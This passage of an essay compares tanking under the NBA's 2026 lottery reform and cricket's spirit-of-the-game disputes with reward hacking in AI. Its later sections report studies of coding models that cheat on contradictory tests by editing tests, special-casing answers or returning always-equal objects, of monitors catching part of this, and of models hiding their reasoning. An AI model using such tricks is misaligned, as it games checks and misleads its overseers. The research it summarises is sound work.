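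The 2019 lottery gave the three worst teams equal odds of winning the first pick, but it still left a good reason to finish last. The draw decided only the first four picks, and the remaining teams then chose in order of their records, worst first. As FanSided's *NBA Draft Lottery odds today put Rockets in control* (2026) explains, the worst team could therefore pick no later than fifth and the second-worst no later than sixth.

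### The reform of May 2026

On 28 May 2026, the club owners voted 29–1 for a lottery that draws all of the first 16 picks. The reform also affects the *play-in*, a short series of matches in which the teams placed seventh to tenth in each conference compete for its last two playoff places. The lottery contains 37 balls, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The NBA thinks it solved its tanking problem* (2026), and a team with more balls has a better chance of an early pick. FanSided gives these odds:

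| Finish | Balls | First pick | Top-five pick | Top-ten pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 2 | 5.4% | 28% | 61% |
| Next seven teams, all outside the play-in | 3 | 8.1% | 39% | 73% |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 2 | 5.4% | 28% | 61% |
| Losers of the matches between seventh and eighth | 1 | 2.7% | 15% | 35% |

A team that drops from fourth-worst to third-worst now loses a lottery ball. Its chance of the first pick falls by 1/37, or 2.7 percentage points, and its chance of a top-five pick falls by 11 points. Dropping further, from third-worst to last, doesn't change either chance. The three worst teams do have the small advantage that they can't pick later than twelfth, while the others can fall to sixteenth.

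But the same 2.7 points now separate tenth place in a conference from eleventh, and there the team with the worse record gets the extra ball. A team in tenth has to win two matches to reach the playoffs. If each is a coin toss, the chances for each place are as follows:

| Place in the conference | Chance of the playoffs | Average number of balls | Chance of the first pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 100% | 0 | 0 |
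| Seventh or eighth | 75% | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| Ninth or tenth | 25% | 2 | 5.4% |
| Eleventh, but not among the league's three worst | 0 | 3 | 8.1% |

If only the first pick matters, a team gains by dropping from tenth to eleventh when that pick is worth more than about nine playoff places (25/2.7). The pick must be worth about 12 playoff places to justify dropping from eighth to ninth, and about 18 to justify dropping from sixth to seventh, so the temptation is strongest for a team that would drop out of the play-in.

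Nine playoff places is a lot, but a team also values the other early picks. Dropping to eleventh raises its chance of a top-five pick by 11 percentage points, so such a pick needs to be worth only 25/11, or about 2.3, playoff places. For a team with injured players and a one-in-ten chance of getting through the play-in, the pick needs to be worth only 0.9 playoff places. In a year with several outstanding young players, that team would do better to miss the play-in.

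Ziller (2026), in *Watching for drop-outs*, also expects tanking to shift to higher-ranked teams that could compete for the play-in but choose not to. FIDE's change to chess ratings had a similar side effect, giving players just below 2650 a new reason to look for weak opponents.

The reform also does less for the teams the draft is meant to help. The three worst teams' combined chance of the first pick has fallen from 42 per cent to 16 per cent. T.J. Highley, a computer scientist at La Salle University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he expects the new system to end tanking but do little for a truly bad team. The second of these predictions is better founded than the first, given the gap between tenth and eleventh place.

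Highley and his students Tannah Duncan and Ilia Volkov propose a different fix in *Carry-Over Lottery Allocation* (2026). Each team that misses the playoffs gets the same number of lottery tickets, whatever its record. A team keeps its unsuccessful tickets for later years and loses tickets when it wins a top pick or does well in the playoffs. A team that is bad for many years therefore builds up a better chance of a top pick, but it gains nothing by losing more games in one season.

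The proposal relies on teams preferring the playoffs to the lottery, but they may not when the new players are exceptional. The researchers suggest getting teams to reveal their real preferences to identify such years, then letting some playoff teams into the lottery. This would reduce the incentive to miss the playoffs, but a lottery with carried-over tickets and a second mechanism for unusual years would be hard to explain to spectators.

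### The start of the 2026–27 season

Early results under the new rules are easy to misread as tanking, because some of the losing teams had less to gain from a poor record. A little over two weeks into the season, Sports Illustrated's *The NBA's New Anti-Tanking Rules, Explained* (2026) listed five teams with one win and seven defeats. Two of them, the Los Angeles Clippers and the Milwaukee Bucks, had already given other clubs a claim on their next first-round pick. A third, Utah, could not get a top-five pick because the new rules bar teams from having one three years in a row.

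By 12 November, Utah had lost 11 of its 12 games, more than any other team. But it had less to gain from losing than almost any other team, so its record suggests that it was weak rather than losing on purpose.

The same ban, and another that stops a team from winning the first pick twice in a row, make finishing eleventh, just outside the play-in, slightly more attractive this season. On the November standings, neither Utah, with two balls, nor the Washington Wizards, who won the last lottery and had three, could win the first pick. That left 32 balls in the draw for it, so the extra ball for finishing eleventh was worth 3.1 percentage points instead of 2.7.

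Teams usually tank late in the season, so the November standings can't show whether the reform works. For a later comparison, Get More Sports' *How new NBA lottery and anti-tanking rules could alter 2026-27 play* reports that teams won a record 281 games by 20 points or more in 2025–26. From February onwards, a third of the games involving the worst teams ended that way. A fall in such games next spring would suggest that the worst teams are trying harder, but it would reveal little about a tenth-placed team that rests two players and loses narrowly.

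### Punishing what the rules allow

Along with the new odds, the NBA gave its commissioner, Adam Silver, wider powers over teams he believes are tanking. According to NBC Sports' *NBA owners overwhelmingly approve new '3-2-1' lottery reform/anti-tanking proposal* (2026), he can fine them up to $10 million, take away lottery balls or make them give up picks. Such powers can cover tactics nobody has thought of yet, but they depend on one person's judgement of why a team lost.

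Cricket has relied on such judgements for much longer. In a one-day cup match in 1979, the English county side Somerset declared its innings closed after scoring one run in one over. Its opponents, Worcestershire, needed two runs to win and soon made them. Somerset chose to lose quickly to protect its lead on the tie-breaker. In a normal defeat, it might have lost that lead and its place in the next round. No rule forbade the declaration, but the authorities expelled Somerset from the competition.

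In 1981, New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie a one-day cricket match against Australia. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to bowl underarm and roll the ball along the ground, so that the batter had no chance of hitting it over the boundary for six. The delivery was legal and Australia's win stood, but the authorities later changed the rules.

In both cases, people objected that the players had broken the *spirit of cricket*, an idea of fair play that the preamble to the laws mentions but doesn't define. The essay *Optimized for Something other than Winning* argues that this vagueness protects the game. If the spirit were a list of rules, players would look for the best tactic the list allowed. Because it is undefined, people argue about whether each new tactic is acceptable, and the sport can then accept it, ban it or leave it in a grey area.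 Footballers exaggerate injuries to win free kicks, according to the essay, because football's rules are clear.

One reader replied that a clever player could learn to predict the judges. A foul in football is whatever the referee calls a foul, and the spirit of cricket is whatever people who care about cricket say it is, so a player could study those people. Another reader answered that this is much harder than searching exact rules written in advance for a gap, because the organisers judge after the player has acted and the player has to guess how they will decide. The essay's author agreed that players could game the spirit in principle, and claimed only that it "resists" gaming.

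The second reader is right that judges have an advantage when they act after the players, but this also has drawbacks. Somerset could not have known from the rules that a declaration would lead to expulsion, and judges may treat similar cases differently. Twenty years later, Australia batted slowly against West Indies to influence who qualified, and went on to win the World Cup. Australia did win that match, but the unwritten standard had not stopped the team from playing to the tie-breaker.

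A standard of good manners can also be exploited. In cricket, the batter at the bowler's end often starts to move towards the other end while the bowler runs in. If the batter leaves his ground too early, the bowler may run him out, but many players expect a warning first. The essay concedes that if a team would never run a batter out this way, its opponents could take advantage by running far down the pitch before each ball.

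Other sports change the written rules to close a loophole after someone has exploited it. Another reader describes a yearly cycle in American football, in which a team finds an exploit, others complain or copy it, and the league bans it before the next season. This is fairer than expelling Somerset because everybody knows the rule before they play, but the first team to find an exploit usually keeps what it won.

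### Secrecy, chance and several measures

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2018) describes judging after the event as one of several ways to make a measure harder to game. An organiser can wait until the results are in to decide part of the measure, such as how much each component counts. Contestants who know that the organiser may discard a component have less reason to inflate it. Manheim warns that this can be unfair or look unfair, and that a late decision teaches contestants less about what the organiser wants. He suggests leaving only part of the measure open, publishing the procedure in advance and giving the decision to somebody with no stake in it.

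Keeping the whole measure secret prevents contestants from aiming at it directly, but they must understand the goal well enough to work towards that instead. The measure tends not to stay secret, because people can infer it from who gets rewarded. Schools therefore write a new examination every year, though pupils who know the usual kinds of question still have an advantage. A sports league would find secrecy even harder, since a team that doesn't know the tie-breaker can't tell whether it needs another goal.

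Combining several measures can help because an exploit that raises one may not raise the others. Choosing one measure at random strengthens this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school can coach pupils for one of three tests. The coaching takes 3 units of effort and brings a benefit worth 6 units if that test counts. A school that knows which test will count gains 3 units by coaching for it. If the organiser picks the test at random afterwards, the average benefit of coaching for one test falls to 2 units, which is less than the effort it takes. Good teaching that would bring 6 units on any of the tests still brings 6.

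The calculation fails if one trick works on all three tests. Manheim adds that a complicated set of measures makes it harder for contestants to see what they should be doing, and for designers to predict how people will game it. Contestants also get no credit for anything the measures leave out. For example, a school judged half on reading and half on arithmetic gets no credit for science or art.

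The draft shows that randomness achieves little by itself. The league used a lottery from 1985, but teams still gained from losing whenever a worse record gave them more lottery balls. Random draws work better when they separate the reward from the result, as in 1984–85, when every team in the lottery had an equal chance, or when they hide a team's next opponent until it has finished its match.

Manheim also suggests using a measure as a minimum standard instead of something to maximise. This removes the reason to keep pushing it higher, but people may then aim at the limit. His example is airlines, which tend to schedule crews for close to the maximum hours regulations allow. Human judgement can also replace or supplement a number, though people may then try to please the judges. He thinks it may be best not to measure at all where every available measure would do more harm than good.

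### Tests that contradict the instructions

Developers of AI systems can use several of these methods too. For example, they can keep the measure secret by hiding the test suite from a coding model. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) examined how much this and other changes reduce cheating.

ImpossibleBench takes ordinary programming tasks, each with written instructions and a set of tests, and changes the tests so that they contradict the instructions. The *one-off* version alters one expected answer. If a function should return 4 for a certain input, the test might require 5. The *conflicting* version adds a second test, so that the same input has to give both 4 and 5. The prompt tells models to follow the instructions where the tests contradict them, and not to change the tests. A model that passes every test must therefore have disobeyed, so the pass rate measures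 cheating, and the ideal score is zero.

The tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which requires repairs to real software spread over many files. Another AI model wrote the altered tests. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked that both the original correct repair and the unrepaired code failed these tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, but Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

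Some models edited the tests, which is tampering. Some wrote a program that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass. A program could also count the test's calls and return 4 on the first and 5 on the second. The most ingenious method was to return, instead of a number, an object defined as equal to anything the test compared it with. The Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 used all of these methods.

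The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often the models cheated on the short problems. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, all of which forbade changing the tests. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85 per cent of the time. The strictest prompt told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape its code to pass. With that prompt, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 per cent to 1 per cent, and o3's fell to 33 per cent.

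Part of that drop may come from removing an ambiguity. The loosest prompt required the model both to follow the instructions and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that passed the tests was still following half of the prompt. But cheating was still common with the second prompt, which did not mention passing the tests. Stricter wording helped much less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated on 66 per cent of the conflicting tasks with a loose prompt and 54 per cent with a strict one.

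Zhong and colleagues used the prompt to discourage cheating, while the researchers who told a model that an exploit was acceptable wanted to limit what else the model learned from using the exploit.

Restricting the models' access to the tests was more dependable. When the researchers hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks, presumably because tests also help in writing honest solutions. When the models could read the tests but not change them, their performance on the ordinary versions recovered. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing the tests, but a model could still write a program to fit the tests it had read.

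Feedback involved a similar trade-off. Letting a model submit several times raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but also raised the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 33 to 38 per cent.

Some models cheated much less when the researchers let them end a task by asking for a person to look at it. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option suits an assistant at work, because a programmer would rather hear that the tests are wrong than get code that cheats to pass them. In sport, by contrast, a team that can't qualify by ordinary play can't ask for a different tie-breaker halfway through the match.

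Some developers might prefer to let the models cheat and catch them afterwards. Zhong and colleagues used other language models as monitors, which detected 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the short problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the larger ones.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the cheating rates don't describe current systems. The tasks were impossible to complete honestly, so a model that cheats on half of them may cheat much less often on tasks it can do. The comparisons between conditions are more useful than the rates, because the researchers could give the same model the same tasks and change one thing at a time.

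### Errors in automatic verifiers

Zhong and colleagues had made their tasks impossible, so they knew that every pass was a cheat. In ordinary training, a developer sees only that an answer passed. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied what happens when training rewards every answer that an automatic check accepts, including some wrong ones. They call the check a *verifier* and any wrong answer it accepts a *hack*.

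Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of all answers that are correct is then p(1 − q), assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct one. Training raises p but doesn't control q. Suppose the verifier accepts 80 per cent of answers and a quarter of those are hacks, so 60 per cent of all answers are correct. If further training raises acceptance to 90 per cent and the hacked share to 40 per cent, the reward goes up but only 54 per cent of all answers are correct.

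The share of hacks among accepted answers at the start of training can determine whether correctness rises or falls. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, acceptance and correctness both improved when 10 per cent of accepted answers were hacks at the start. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout. When hacks make up more of the accepted answers, more of the training signal strengthens them.

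Moya and colleagues prove that developers can't detect this by studying the training data, however carefully, if the data contain no information about correctness except the verifier's decisions. Two versions of a training run could produce identical records even if every accepted answer is right in one and half are wrong in the other. The verifier accepts the same answers in both, so the model receives the same rewards and changes in the same way. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on the record is guaranteed to remove hacks without also removing correct answers.

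A person can still find these errors by reading the answers, and each mistake they find adds information that the verifier didn't supply. Moya and colleagues call this an *audit* and use audits to correct the training.

The method finds the change to the model that would make the audited hacks less likely, then removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate. If the acceptance rate stays the same while hacks become less common, correct answers must become more common by the same amount. For example, if 90 per cent of answers pass and hacks fall from 50 to 40 per cent of all answers, correct answers rise from 40 to 50 per cent.

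The researchers tested this on a small language model that had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that ended with the right two digits but had mistakes before them, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, hacks and answers that the verifier would reject.

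| Training method | Accepted by the verifier | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| With audits of every accepted answer | not given here | 97.2% |
| With audits of a random quarter | not given here | 95.2% |

With the verifier alone, the model learned to copy the hint almost every time. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, which matters because most of the cost of auditing is people's time. But the hack was always the same, so a few audits were enough to train the model to avoid it. A coding model may have many unrelated ways to game a test, and finding one does little to reveal the others. The auditors also made no mistakes, which is unrealistic for long programs or proofs.

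Moya and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that found hacks of this kind in less artificial settings. In one, by Helff and colleagues, models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but many listed the label of each example instead, and the verifier accepted these lists. In the other, by Khalifa and colleagues, reinforcement learning amplified hacks that models had learned in earlier training.

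Developers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but penalising reasoning about exploits can teach the model to hide that reasoning while still using them.

### What makes repair easier

Exploits are easier to find in sport than in trained AI systems, because opponents have a strong interest in exposing them and thousands of spectators may be watching. Jim Fox's team protested about Onishchenko's sword within minutes, and everyone at the ground could see what Somerset had done. When a model copies a hint, no opponent has a reason to expose it, so the developer has to pay someone to look.

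AI developers can test a repair more easily than sports leagues can. Zhong and colleagues could give GPT-5 the same tasks under four different prompts. The NBA gets one season a year, each with different rosters and a different draft class, and it can't replay 2025–26 under the new lottery to see whether Utah would have tried harder. It has therefore limited the reform to three drafts, after which the owners must vote again.

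A league also has to persuade the people whose behaviour it wants to change. The Memphis Grizzlies cast the only vote against the reform. Hoops Rumors (2026) suggests they objected because they had a claim on Utah's 2027 pick, which lost value under a limit on top-five picks that counted drafts already held. An AI developer doesn't need agreement to hide a test or change a reward overnight, and can return to an earlier copy of the model if the change goes wrong.

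Contestants respond to a new rule as soon as they understand it. A team that was losing on purpose to get a better draft pick can start trying to win the next day. A trained model, however, may keep using an exploit after the reward for it is removed, until further training weakens the behavior. Stopping training early and penalizing the model for moving too far from its original policy can limit the damage, but neither fixes the faulty scorer.

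Organisers can also explain what a rule is for, and most contestants will understand, even if they don't comply. Language models can follow an explanation to some extent. GPT-5 did so on the short problems, but it still cheated on more than half of the larger ones when given the same kind of instruction. For larger problems, developers would do better to protect the tests and check a sample of the answers than to rely on the wording of the prompt.
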